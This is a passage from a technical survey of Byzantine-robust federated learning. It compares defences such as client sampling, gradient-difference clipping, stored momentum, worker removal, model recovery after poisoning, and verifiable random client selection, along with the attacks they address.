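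They also trained a simple model for 300 rounds using the coordinate-wise median. With 30% participation, its squared error fell below 0.001, but with 3% it stayed near 0.01. Skipping every round with fewer than eight participants removed the sudden jumps in error but slowed training. Saving up updates until eight had arrived kept most of the speed. The preprint still contains drafting marks and misattributes at least one cited paper, so these simulations are weak evidence. A minimum of eight also doesn't help if most of the available clients are malicious.

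### Limiting the damage of a captured round

FedRo tries to prevent captured rounds altogether, whereas Malinovsky and colleagues accept that some will happen and limit what an attacker can do in them. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, is based on the idea that gradients change little when the model changes little.

The server keeps a running estimate g of the gradient. In most rounds it draws a small sample, and each client computes its gradient at the new model x′ and at the previous model x. The client sends only the difference between the two. The server clips every difference to a maximum length λ, then combines the clipped differences with a robust rule and adds the result to g:

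new g = g + A(clip(Δ₁), …, clip(Δ_C))

λ = α · ‖x′ − x‖

Here Δᵢ is client i's difference, C is the number of clients in the sample, A is the robust rule and α is a constant. If the loss is smooth with constant L, an honest gradient cannot change by more than L · ‖x′ − x‖, so setting α to 2L does not alter honest differences unless the clients compress their messages. Malicious differences are also limited to size λ, so even if every client in the sample is malicious, g moves by no more than a fixed multiple of λ, which shrinks as the model converges.

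Errors would still build up in g, so with a small probability p, the server starts afresh by drawing a larger sample and asking for full gradients instead of differences. That sample must be large enough to keep the malicious share within what the rule tolerates. With 15 attackers and a rule that tolerates 40%, it needs 38 clients.

Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on a9a, a standard binary classification dataset, with 15 honest and five malicious clients. Each client had the whole dataset, and the server drew four clients a round. They devised an attack called shift-back, in which the malicious clients behave honestly until they form a majority of the sample, then send a vector that points from the current model back to the starting point. They have that majority, at least three of the four clients, in about 3% of draws. This was enough to keep the method stuck at the start without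 clipping, but with clipping it converged steadily to the exact solution. The clipped version also needed less total computation than one in which all clients took part every round.

Malinovsky and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with data that differed between clients. They used a simplified version of their method that clips the distance between each client's momentum and the previous combined update. Under four attacks, training with clipping went at least as well as training without it, and no rule withstood the shift-back attack without clipping. They have no proof that the simplified version converges.

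Allouah and colleagues object to the error bound. They overstate the requirement when they say that the analysis relies on all clients taking part with probability p, since the larger sample need not include everyone. Their main objection is stronger. The error that remains after long training is of the order of G²/p, and a better bound would not divide by p. A full gradient uses every example a client has, so p must be small to limit computation, typically about 1/m, where m is the number of examples per client. With 500 examples per client, dividing by p makes the remaining error in the bound 500 times larger. Malinovsky and colleagues allow p to grow with the batch size, so batches of 50 would reduce the factor to 10.

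The objection doesn't apply when all clients draw on the same data, because G is then zero. Clipping is more attractive in that case, especially if the server can reach only a few clients at a time. When clients' data differ greatly, FedRo avoids the 1/p factor, but it must sample a minimum number of clients, and its κ is large near that minimum.

### Filling in for the clients not drawn

The strongest recent results come from Otsuka and colleagues, whose method, DeMoA, goes back to counting every client in every round. The server stores the latest momentum vector it has received from each client. Each round, it updates the vectors of the sampled clients, then applies the robust rule to all n stored vectors. The malicious share of the rule's input is therefore always b/n, even if every sampled client is malicious.

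Old vectors become less accurate as the model changes, so the server shrinks them. Here p is now the chance that the server samples a client, and α is the weight of a new gradient. In each round, the server multiplies every stored vector by 1 − αp and adds α times the new gradient for sampled clients only. A client loses influence the longer it goes unsampled. The remaining error is of the order of (b/n)G², without the division by p.

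Otsuka and colleagues consider FedRo's client samples too large to save much communication. They also criticise its lack of momentum, which leaves it open to attackers that repeat a small bias. The proven form of clipping needs large batches or full gradients, which they consider impractical for deep learning.

The DeMoA experiments used 25 clients, five of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, each client had a 10% chance of selection, so malicious clients outnumbered honest ones in about 7% of rounds. Federated averaging with a robust aggregation rule collapsed within the first pass through the data, with or without momentum. On MNIST with 50% participation, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in only about one round in 2,200, and federated averaging collapsed in the third or fourth pass. The simplified clipping method remained stable in most settings but was less accurate than DeMoA, and its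 results varied widely when clients' data differed.

DeMoA had the best final accuracy in most settings, though it did poorly with some robust rules. In an example from Otsuka and colleagues, the proof requires a malicious share below 1/(600(1 − p)), which is about 0.2% at 10% participation, while the tests used 20%. With 25 clients, this condition would not allow even one attacker, though they call it mild because it does not tighten to zero as participation falls. They leave attacks designed against stored momentum to future work.

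The practical obstacle is memory, because the server must store a vector as long as the model for every client, even those that never return. For a model with ten million parameters at four bytes each, a million clients would need 40 terabytes. This requirement rules out the method for many phone networks, though few hospital networks.

### How many clients an attacker really controls

The required sample depends heavily on b/n, the malicious share of clients, and there is little basis for choosing a value. In experiments, Allouah and colleagues tested shares of 10% and 20%, Maric and Abbas 15%, Otsuka and colleagues 20%, and Malinovsky and colleagues 25%. None of these shares was measured in a deployed system. A share of 20% is conceivable in a group of 25 organisations, where it means five malicious members. Among a million phones, an attacker would have to compromise 200,000 devices or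 register that many false ones.

The attackers in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* were a far smaller share of the pool, 8 of 80,000 participants, or 0.01%. At that level, a malicious majority in any round is hardly a concern. A server that selects one client per round has a 95% chance of completing 500 rounds without selecting an attacker, and FedRo's formula requires only six clients per round. The eight attackers could never outnumber the honest clients in a sample of 16 or more, but their backdoor did not require a majority. Random sampling from a very large pool can therefore make malicious majorities extremely rare and still leave the model open to this kind of attack.

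## Remembering past conduct and removing offenders

Random sampling limits how often attackers outnumber honest clients, but the attackers stay in the pool. The server has to identify them before it can remove them. Comparing many reports from the same participant reveals a bias that is not visible in a single report.

### How long a small bias takes to show

In the earlier example, the worker adds 0.3σ to every report, and after 100 reports its total is three standard deviations from the mean for an honest worker. In general, a bias of βσ reaches z standard deviations after (z/β)² reports, so an attacker that cuts its bias to 0.03σ can stay for 10,000 reports before its total is equally far from the mean.

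Reducing the bias gains the attacker little, however. When a lone attacker among n workers has a total three standard deviations from the mean, it has moved the model by 3/√n times the model's accumulated noise, whatever the size of the bias. With ten workers, that shift is slightly smaller than the noise.

After 100 reports, the server would catch this attacker only half the time, because noise in the attacker's reports can keep its total below the threshold. Catching it 98% of the time takes about 280 reports. A lower threshold would catch the attacker sooner but would flag more honest workers. Even at three standard deviations, a single check wrongly flags about one honest worker in 370, and checking after every round creates many more chances for a false alarm.

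### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues use this effect without storing anything about individual workers at the server. Each worker i keeps a vector mᵢ, which starts at zero, and updates it in every round:

new mᵢ = (1 − α) mᵢ + α gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the worker's latest gradient and α is a number between 0 and 1. The worker sends mᵢ instead of gᵢ. The server combines the workers' vectors with a robust rule and uses the result to update the model.

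The vector is roughly an average of the worker's last 1/α gradients. With α = 0.01, the noise in an honest worker's vector falls from σ to about 0.07σ. An attacker that keeps a bias of 0.3σ is then more than four standard deviations from the others, so a robust rule can limit its effect in a single round. To stay within the spread of the honest workers' vectors, the attacker has to cut its bias to about 0.07σ.

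A malicious worker can ignore the formula and send any vector. The defence still works because it depends on the honest workers' vectors being close together. But it never identifies the attackers, so the server can't remove them.

If a fraction δ of the n workers is malicious, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of the order of

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ))

This shrinks to zero as training goes on, so worker momentum avoids the lasting error that Theorem II establishes for memoryless rules. The proof sets α proportional to 1/√T, so longer training runs need longer memories.

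Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which five were malicious in most attacks and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved every robust rule they tried, especially against attacks that hide a small bias in the noise. Longer averaging made training more stable.

Later methods keep the same basic design. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) averages each worker's gradients twice and compresses the messages. With eight malicious workers among 20, its two methods converged quickly on a simple classification task, while an earlier method, Byz-VR-MARINA, fluctuated widely. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies worker momentum to Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum matrix before each step. With α = 0.1, it reached about 83% accuracy under one of the standard attacks. The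 paper claims an advantage only for the attacks it tested, in simulations with all the workers on a single GPU.

### SafeguardSGD

The method with per-worker totals from Allen-Zhu and colleagues is called SafeguardSGD. It keeps its records at the server, so it can remove workers. For each worker, the server stores two running sums of gradients, one over a short window of rounds and one over a long window. Each round has four steps:

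1. The server adds each worker's new gradient to both of that worker's sums.
2. For each window, it looks for a reference worker, whose sum is within a threshold distance of the sums of more than half the workers.
3. It removes every worker whose sum, in either window, is more than twice the threshold away from the reference.
4. It takes the plain average of the remaining workers' gradients and moves the model.

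The sums reset to zero at the end of each window, but in the basic version removal is permanent. The thresholds grow with the square root of the window length because honest workers' sums vary by about that much. An attacker can avoid removal by staying below the threshold, but then the total bias it adds also grows only with the square root of time. This affects the model no more than extra noise would, so a plain average is safe in step 4.

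The theory requires two windows because descending a slope and escaping a saddle point take different numbers of rounds. In the experiments, one window usually worked almost as well as two.

The constants in the proof make the removal threshold too high to be useful. For the version with a single window, m workers and a failure risk set by p, the threshold is 8√(T ln(16mT/p)) over T rounds, in units of the largest possible error in one honest gradient. With ten workers, 1,000 rounds and p = 0.01, this is about 1,030. Since no worker can be off by more than 1,000 units in 1,000 rounds, the server would never remove anyone. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead set their thresholds by running the task on an honest worker beforehand.

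In CIFAR-10 tests with four attackers among ten workers, SafeguardSGD removed every attacker that reversed the sign of its gradients, and the trained model reached 92% accuracy. The best competing rule reached 60% against the same attack. SafeguardSGD caught none of the workers that trained on false labels or sent gradients 1,000 rounds old, but these attacks barely affected its accuracy.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. The attackers reversed their gradients and scaled them to 0.6 times their original size, just small enough to avoid removal. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it was about 60%, compared with 68% under the hidden-bias attack. When the attackers used a factor of 0.7 instead, the server removed anywhere from none to all four of them, and CIFAR-10 accuracy returned to about 92%. An attacker that knows the thresholds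 can therefore keep doing limited harm throughout training.

Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal "a decision of high risk". They also object that the proof requires a hard upper limit on the noise, which even normally distributed noise does not have. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say that their results extend to noise in which large errors are sufficiently rare, with additional logarithmic factors. This extension does not cover noise in which very large values are more frequent, which Karimireddy and colleagues consider typical of language tasks and unbalanced data. With such noise, a few unusual batches could push an honest worker over the threshold.

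### Sampling and encryption leave less to record

A client that takes part in 5% of rounds needs about 2,000 rounds to supply 100 reports. Each of its reports also has more weight, because fewer clients share the average. Suppose the server draws ten of 200 clients each round, and ten of the 200 are attackers that add 0.3σ. If the loss is flat, they move the model by about 30σ before the server has 100 reports from each. If all 200 clients took part every round, the server would have those reports after 100 rounds, and the drift would be only 1.5σ. (The noise that builds up in the model also grows by a factor of 20, from 0.7σ to 14σ.)

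If a network has a million phones and selects 1,000 per round, collecting 100 reports from each phone would take 100,000 rounds. Keeping records of individual conduct is therefore realistic for a group of hospitals or companies, but much less so for a large phone network.

Sampling also weakens worker momentum. With α = 0.01, a client selected in 5% of rounds averages gradients that go back about 2,000 rounds, most of them computed on long-outdated models. Otsuka and colleagues trained with 20 honest clients, half of whom took part in each round, and found that ordinary momentum made almost no difference. Their method DeMoA, which uses stored vectors, did better because it corrects for the age of each client's contribution.

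Secure aggregation can remove the record altogether, because clients mask their updates cryptographically so that the server learns only the sum. SafeguardSGD needs each client's individual update, so it cannot work with secure aggregation. Worker momentum still carries information from past rounds, since each client stores its own momentum vector, but most robust rules need to compare those vectors individually. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that centred clipping is compatible with secure aggregation, because a single clipping step needs only the sum of the clipped vectors. But a malicious client won't clip its own vector voluntarily, so the system needs a way to check the vector's length without revealing its contents.

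*PVBRF-ID* (2026), a design for detecting intrusions in oilfield networks, splits each site's update between two servers and accepts it only if its length is within a limit. With the tightest limit tested, the system rejected 43.5% of honest updates. It accepted 82.4% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical data, but only 33.7% from the least typical third. With the loosest limit, it rejected 0.9% of honest updates and, under a sign-reversal attack, detected intrusions slightly better than with the tightest. Acceptance results also reveal something about a site's data, and a server that used them as a record of conduct would mainly be recording which sites had unusual data.

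### When the malicious workers change

Long memories work poorly when the set of malicious workers changes over time. A worker that recovers from corruption needs about 1/α rounds to clear most of the false gradients from its momentum vector. Dorfman and colleagues call this the healing phase and construct an attack that prevents it from finishing.

Their example has three workers, only one of which is malicious at any time. The corruption moves to the next worker every 1/(3α) rounds. With α = 0.01, that is every 33 rounds, so a worker has about 67 rounds to recover before its next turn, but its bias falls only to about half in that time. After the first full cycle, all three vectors always contain at least 48% of the attacker's chosen bias. Although two-thirds of the workers are honest at any moment, no robust rule can correct this, because every vector it receives is contaminated. With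 α of about 1/√T, the attacker needs only about 3√T switches over T rounds.

The demonstration of the attack used a problem with two parameters and ran for 3,000 rounds. A stronger attack led to a larger final error when the malicious worker kept changing, even with a median, but made no clear difference when the same worker stayed malicious. A worker that detected that it had been corrupted could clear its vector and start again, but the attack works because recovered workers continue without doing so.

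DynaBRO, the method of Dorfman and colleagues, replaces memory across rounds with extra gradients inside a round. It gets nearly the same effect as the very large batches discussed earlier, at a much lower cost, from a technique called multi-level Monte Carlo estimation:

1. The server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2ᴶ gradients on the current model.
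3. The server applies a robust rule three times: to one gradient per worker, to averages of half of each worker's gradients, and to averages of all of them. Call the results A₀, Aⱼ₋₁ and Aⱼ, where the subscript j is the value of J.
4. The server moves the model along A₀ + 2ᴶ(Aⱼ − Aⱼ₋₁). If 2ᴶ is greater than T, it uses A₀ alone.

J is drawn with probability 1/2ᴶ, which cancels the factor 2ᴶ. The average result is therefore A₀ + (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + …, which reduces to the result for the largest permitted batch. That batch contains between T/2 and T gradients per worker, so attackers can shift the average result by at most an amount on the order of 1/√T.

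Workers compute few gradients on average because large batches are rare. Each possible value of J adds one gradient to the average, since it requires 2ᴶ gradients with probability 1/2ᴶ. For a run of 1,000 rounds, each worker computes an average of about nine gradients per round, although an occasional round needs 512. The total is about 9,000 gradients per worker, compared with a million if every batch were large.

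The factor 2ᴶ also magnifies errors if a worker turns malicious partway through a round. DynaBRO therefore checks whether the difference between Aⱼ and Aⱼ₋₁ is small enough to be explained by noise from honest workers, and uses A₀ alone if it is not. With this check, d rounds containing such changes add an error proportional to d/T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The rest of the error shrinks as 1/√T, so the method tolerates on the order of √T such rounds.

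Dorfman and colleagues compare how far back each method depends on past computations. The last column applies their formulas to 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants and smaller factors:

| Method | Length of memory | For T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) rounds | 316 rounds |
| Worker momentum | √T rounds | 100 rounds |
| DynaBRO | log T gradients, all in one round | about 13 gradients |

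Besides the MNIST test with 17 workers, they trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers that turned malicious at random for a fixed number of rounds. All methods had the same budget of gradients. When about a tenth of the workers were malicious at any time, momentum over roughly the last ten gradients did slightly better than their method. When the share was a third or more, and sometimes above half, their method did much better. The experiments left out the check for changes within a round, so they don't show how well that check works in practice.

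DynaBRO keeps no record from one round to the next, so it cannot remove an attacker that stays throughout training. These tests don't measure this drawback.

### Wrongful removal and earned trust

The proofs for SafeguardSGD and worker momentum assume that all workers draw on the same data. Suppose an honest client's gradients are off by 0.3σ because its users are unusual. Its total is then off by 0.3σT, like the attacker's, and the server would remove it after the same number of reports. A longer record makes it easier to detect that a client is different, but not to determine why.

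*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists what wrongly accused clients can lose, including their reputation, payments and chances to collaborate, and argues that designers should weigh these losses against the risk from an undetected attacker. The model can also lose useful data when a client is removed. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of federated learning among a few hospitals, separates this loss from the damage done by an attack. For each run in which a hospital turns malicious, it includes a control run without that hospital, so any loss of accuracy in the control run comes from the missing data.

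A server that counts rejections over time can evict honest clients even if its error rate is low. *FUSE* (2026) measured how often a screening method rejected honest clients under seven attack conditions. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 3.45% of reports from the fifth of honest clients with the highest loss and 3.15% from the half with the lowest loss, so on average it was only slightly more likely to reject clients that the model served badly. Under some attacks, though, it mainly removed honest clients with unusual mixtures of classes. If a server evicted clients after three rejections, a client with a 3% rejection rate would have a nearly 60% chance of eviction within 100 reports, assuming independent rejections.

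A server can reduce this harm by letting clients return. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested a version of SafeguardSGD that readmits everyone at the end of each long window, and accuracy stayed high under the hidden-bias attack. Readmission also recovers the data of workers that had a temporary fault. If the server needs 100 rounds to catch an attacker and readmits it every 1,000 rounds, the attacker is active about a tenth of the time. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on the window length. Islam et al. (2025) suspend suspicious clients temporarily in *FairEquityFL* and accept that this makes participation less equal.

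Other systems reduce a client's influence gradually. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) gives each client a reputation score based on its performance, how unusual its updates are and how it behaves over time. Updates from clients with low scores still count, but with less weight. A single false alarm therefore does less harm, although an attacker also keeps some influence.

Attackers can also exploit scores that reward good behaviour. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that an attacker can behave well to gain trust and attack later, or collude with others if participants grade each other. Suppose a client's score is its share of good rounds, and the server excludes clients below 50%. After 1,000 good rounds, an attacker could misbehave for the next 1,000 without being excluded. If the score instead gives a 5% weight to the latest round, it falls from 100% to below 50%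 after 14 bad rounds. But the attacker can repair the score with a short period of good behaviour before reaching that point.

SafeguardSGD is less vulnerable to this tactic because good behaviour doesn't earn credit. In one test, the attackers behaved honestly for half a pass through the data before they began to hide a bias in their reports. Their distance from the reference then grew in proportion to time, and the server detected them quickly. Within a window, an attacker can bring its sum back towards the reference only by pushing the model the other way, which also undoes the drift. (This reasoning does not extend to backdoors, where the harm isn't proportional to the size of the push.)

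Reputation scores are also only as reliable as the test used to compute them. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) simulated attackers that plant backdoors without standing out. When participants' data differed, the attackers' reputations under one existing system, AutoDFL, remained as high as about 0.85. With a better filter, called FLAME, the average gap between the reputations of honest and malicious participants was about 0.61.

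### What a removed attacker leaves in the model

Removing an attacker stops further damage, but the model still contains the effects of its earlier updates. The server can return to a saved copy from before the attack began. If the attacker was active from the start, there is no clean copy, and the server has to retrain the model from scratch without the attacker.

*FedTrident* (2026), a system for classifying road conditions, stores one running total per client so that it can subtract a removed client's averaged contributions. Subtracting everything an attacker contributed can overcorrect the model, because later updates from honest clients were responses to the contaminated model. Suppose an attacker pushes the model by one unit per round for 1,000 rounds, while honest updates remove 1% of the error each round. The error levels off at about 100 units, so subtracting all 1,000 would leave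 the model about 900 units off in the opposite direction.

FedRecover, a 2023 method by Cao, Jia and colleagues, deals with this by replaying the training without the removed clients. It avoids asking the remaining clients to repeat all their work by estimating what they would have sent:

estimated update = stored update + H · (recovered model − original model)

H is an approximation of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes when the model changes. The server builds it from past models and updates using L-BFGS, a standard technique. In a similar scheme from *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), clients send exact updates at the start of the recovery, the server uses estimates in the middle, and clients send exact updates again at the end to correct the remaining error.

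Keeping every client update requires a lot of storage. For a model with ten million parameters at four bytes each, the updates from 20 clients over 200 rounds take up 160 gigabytes. FedEraser and Crab both replay the training with some new computation by clients. FedEraser takes the size of each update from the stored record and its direction from retraining, while Crab saves time by using only selected rounds and clients.

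*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called FAUN that starts from the contaminated model instead. The server averages each removed client's last ten updates and uses a small set of clean data to adjust the result towards the most harmful nearby direction. For about ten rounds, it pushes the model away from that direction while the remaining clients continue training. Normal training then repairs the remaining damage. Taken literally, the published formulas would repeat the harmful step, apparently because of a sign error. Since any client might later be removed, the server has to store the last ten updates from every client, which take up eight gigabytes in the same example.

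They tested recovery on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious. One attack had reduced accuracy to 70.4%, while a backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered inputs:

| Method | Accuracy after the first attack | Backdoor success | Accuracy after the backdoor | Time for the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 790 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
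| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 93.7% | 376 s |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

All the methods almost eliminated the backdoor, and they differed mainly in accuracy and time. FedRecover took nearly twice as long as retraining, but its main purpose is to move work from the clients to the server, which this comparison doesn't reflect. FAUN was the fastest, partly because it ran for 50 rounds and the others ran for 200. It also came closest to retraining in accuracy, but it needs clean data at the server, which many federated systems don't have.

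Stored updates also create a privacy risk, and secure aggregation would prevent the server from collecting them. *PDLRecover* (2025) uses secret sharing, which splits the historical information into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. The calculation with the approximate Hessian is linear, so participants can do it on the pieces without exposing anyone's model.

Recovery also depends on correct detection. Zhao and colleagues assume that the server has found all the malicious clients. If it misses one, that client takes part in the recovery and can contaminate the model again. If it wrongly flags an honest client, it removes what the model learned from that client. *FedUP* (2025), which erases a client's influence by pruning parts of the network, tests this second case and warns that it can reduce the model's performance.

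## Making the draw unpredictable and counting each party once

The sample-size calculations assume that someone draws the sample honestly and that every party has one place in the pool. An attacker that can foresee or steer the draw doesn't have to rely on luck, and one that registers many times has more chances of being picked even in a fair draw. If registration is free, an evicted attacker can also register again immediately.

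### A server that picks its accomplices

In ordinary federated learning, the server draws the clients for each round and nobody can check how. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 100,000 clients, 99% of them honest. A round usually involves a few hundred clients, so a malicious server can fill it entirely with accomplices from the other 1,000.

The server already controls the model, so it needs accomplices only to get at private data. In secure aggregation, each client protects its update with two secrets and gives the other participants shares of both. Any t shares recover a secret, and the server is supposed to obtain only one secret per client. But it can tell half of the honest participants that a client has dropped out and the other half that it hasn't, to collect shares of both secrets. With s participants, this recovers both secrets if at least 2t − s of them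 are accomplices, which is 40 out of 100 when t = 70.

Trusted hardware does not fully solve the problem. Some systems run the server's code in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the owner still controls the messages going in and out, and can reset the enclave to an earlier saved state. An owner who dislikes a draw can do this and draw again.

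In one experiment, the server drew 50 clients out of 100 but always left out 25 that held pictures of trucks, and the model became bad at recognising trucks. The server doesn't have to know who holds which pictures, because it can repeat a round with different clients missing and compare the resulting models. DIST-FL prevents these repeats by running enclaves on several servers with a shared record that none can roll back. The lead server must also wait for several servers to report which updates have arrived, so it can't quietly drop some.

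### A lottery with private tickets

With a verifiable random function (VRF), participants can run the draw themselves. Each participant has a secret key and a matching public key, and uses the secret key to compute a number β and a proof π from an input x. Anyone with the public key can use π to check that β is correct. Only one β passes the check for each key and input, so a participant can't try again for a better number. β looks random to anyone without the secret key or the proof.

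Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, in *Algorand*, use a VRF to choose the committees that run a cryptocurrency. They call the method cryptographic sortition:

1. Every user reads a public seed from the blockchain.
2. Each user applies its secret key to the seed joined with the name of a role, such as proposing a block.
3. The resulting number tells the user how many seats it has won, which is usually none. Nobody else knows yet.
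4. A winner does its job and attaches the proof to its message. The others check the proof before they accept the message.

Lotto, by Jiang and colleagues, adapts this to client selection. If VRF outputs range from 0 to m and the server wants about s of n clients, a client takes part when its output β is below m · s/n. Lotto raises this limit by a factor of 1.3 so that enough clients come forward, and the server is supposed to drop the surplus at random. A malicious server would drop only honest clients, but this raises the expected malicious share by a factor of at most about 1.3. The server could also understate n to let more accomplices qualify, so clients refuse to join if n is below an agreed minimum. The participants then check each other's proofs and sign the list of names, which stops the server from showing them different lists.

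If 1,000 of 200,000 clients are malicious and 200 are drawn at random for each round, the chance that more than 5% of a round is malicious is at most about 1 in 8 million, whereas a server that chooses clients freely can guarantee it. In tests with up to 700 clients, Lotto lengthened rounds by at most 10%.

Jiang and colleagues also considered letting the server compute every client's number from its public key. This gives the same protection in a single round, but the server can then work out all future draws. It can find which honest clients will be selected most often and keep them whenever it drops the surplus, which exposes more of their data.

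Even with private tickets, colluding clients in Lotto can calculate in advance when many of them will win together, because the input is the round number. If they could choose their own keys, they could also discard keys until they found some that win early, so Lotto has the key registry generate the keys. A seed that nobody knows at registration deals with both problems, and *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) takes its seed from a blockchain.

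But whoever produces the seed may be able to steer it. *Dordis* (2022) proposes that the server apply a VRF to a digest of the current model, on the grounds that manipulating the model to get a particular draw is hard. If nobody checks how the server computed the model, though, the server can change the last decimal place of one parameter to get a new digest and a new draw. To get a malicious majority among five clients from a pool of 150 with 15 attackers, it would need about 140 attempts on average. For a sample of 26 to be half malicious, it would need about two billion.

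### Commit and reveal

Participants can also produce a random number together. Suppose ten nodes, numbered 0 to 9, want to choose a coordinator:

1. Each node picks a random number from 0 to 9. It publishes a hash of that number, its own name and a long random string. The hash is a fingerprint that commits the node to its number without disclosing it.
2. Once all ten hashes are public, the nodes publish their numbers and strings, and everyone checks them against the hashes.
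3. The nodes add up the numbers. The last digit of the sum is the number of the coordinator.

If all ten nodes reveal their numbers, one honest node is enough to make the result random, because the others had to commit without knowing its number. Without the name in the hash, a node could copy another's hash, wait for that node to reveal its number, and then reveal the same one, so their sum would always be even. Aero, a system for training on phones, uses similar commitments to stop devices from copying each other's encrypted updates.

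The node that reveals last can bias the draw. It already knows the other nine numbers, so it can calculate the result and refuse to reveal its own number if it would lose. If the others then start again, a lone attacker that refuses once raises its chance of becoming coordinator from 10% to 19%.

If the others continue without the missing numbers, colluding nodes can do much better. Suppose three of them commit to 1, 2 and 4 and wait until everyone else has revealed. By choosing which numbers to reveal, they can add anything from 0 to 7 to the sum. At least one of these eight choices selects one of the three, so one of them gets the role whatever the honest numbers are.

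Protocols can stop the last node from influencing the draw by withholding its number in several ways. They can fine or evict a node that doesn't reveal, but this also punishes honest nodes that lose their connection, and an attacker may consider the role worth the fine. Each node can instead give the others shares of its number when it commits, so that a large enough group can reconstruct it. Refusing to reveal then changes nothing, provided that the attackers hold too few shares to reconstruct the honest numbers early and the honest nodes hold enough to recover the missing ones. Protocols can also pass the sum of the numbers through a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a fixed time even on many machines. If that time is longer than the period allowed for revealing, the last node can't learn the result before it has to decide whether to reveal.

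A lottery based on a verifiable random function (VRF) largely prevents participants from biasing the draw by withholding values, since a winner that stays silent only gives up its seat. However, a participant that produces the next seed and can calculate it before publishing can still influence the next draw by choosing whether to release it.

### Taking over the winners after the draw

An attacker that can't influence the draw can still wait for the result and then break into the winners' machines or disconnect them. After a commit-and-reveal draw, the attacker learns who won at the same time as the winners, before they have done any work.

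Algorand uses a new committee for each step of its protocol. Committee members reveal themselves only when they send their message, and then have no further role. Gilad and colleagues contrast this with designs that keep the same committee for a day, which are secure only if an attacker needs more than a day to take over the committee's members.

Terms this short are practical in Algorand because its members hold no secrets apart from their own keys. In Aero, committee members hold shares of the key that decrypts the combined updates, and they have to pass those shares on to the next committee. The handover uses 125 MiB of network traffic and about three minutes of processor time per member.

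Past members can also be worth attacking. Algorand Foundation's *Pixel* describes an attacker that corrupts members after they have approved a block and uses their signing keys to approve a different one. Members can prevent this by regularly replacing their signing keys and deleting the old ones.

### Aero's committees of 45

Liu and Gupta (2023), in *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator*, designed Aero for up to about a billion phones and a server that may occasionally turn malicious. They assume that at most 3% of devices are malicious. In a population of a billion, that is 30 million phones, which they consider far more than a large botnet. Aero draws committees using a method that Orchard, an earlier system, took from Algorand.

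One of the committees has 45 members and can tolerate 18 malicious ones. Liu and Gupta put the chance of drawing more than 18 below 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The average number of malicious members is μ = 45 × 0.03 = 1.35, and a standard Chernoff bound limits the chance of drawing A or more to

e^(A − μ) · (μ/A)^A

For A = 18, this is 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the published figure is correct. It is also conservative, because the exact binomial probabilities for 19 to 45 malicious members add up to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, roughly 7,000 times less.

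The chance depends far more on the assumed 3% than on the choice of formula. If 20% of the devices were malicious, the exact chance would be about 1 in 1,800 for a single committee, and Aero draws several committees every round. The server also publishes the members' public keys at the end of the draw, before they start work. Aero therefore depends on the attacker being unable to take over many chosen phones within a round.

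### BEFL's race for seats

BEFL replaces the server with mobile base stations that maintain a blockchain. Jin, Hu and colleagues, in *Lightweight Blockchain-empowered Secure and Efficient Federated Edge Learning*, give each node a stake, a score that grows when it serves on a committee or produces an accepted block. Each node applies its VRF key to the latest block. If node i has a stake of sᵢ out of a total of S, it becomes a candidate with probability

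αK · sᵢ / S

Here K is the committee size and α controls the number of candidates. With K = 15 and α = 3, an average of 45 nodes become candidates, and the first 15 to come forward form the committee. One node combines the clients' updates, the committee members repeat the calculation, and the result is accepted if more than two-thirds of them vote for it.

In a test on CIFAR-10, collusion by a third of the nodes, which voted against correct results and proposed random models, did not reduce accuracy. With 100 nodes, forming the committee took about 0.1 seconds and voting took about 92 seconds. Doubling the committee to 30 members doubled the voting time.

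The test didn't include attackers that exploit the first-come rule. If 33 of 100 nodes with equal stakes are malicious, a fair draw of 15 has about a 0.07% chance of giving them the 11 seats they need to approve a false model. If malicious candidates always come forward first, that chance rises to about 94%. They also earn more stake, which improves their chances in later draws. Waiting for a deadline and seating the 15 candidates with the lowest numbers relative to their stakes would remove the advantage of speed.

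### When one party holds many identities

If a lottery treats all identities equally, a party that holds half of the identities wins half of the seats on average. Taking part under many identities is called a Sybil attack. Drawing a larger sample doesn't help, because the attacker's share of the seats then tends to be closer to its share of the identities.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) measured the effect of false hospitals in a simulation where ten hospitals learned to predict deaths from real patient records. The model was scored by AUC, which is 1 for perfect ranking of patients and 0.5 for guessing. The coordinate-wise median kept the AUC at 0.892 when five false hospitals sent the same random vector, but the AUC fell to 0.5 when there were ten, half of all participants.

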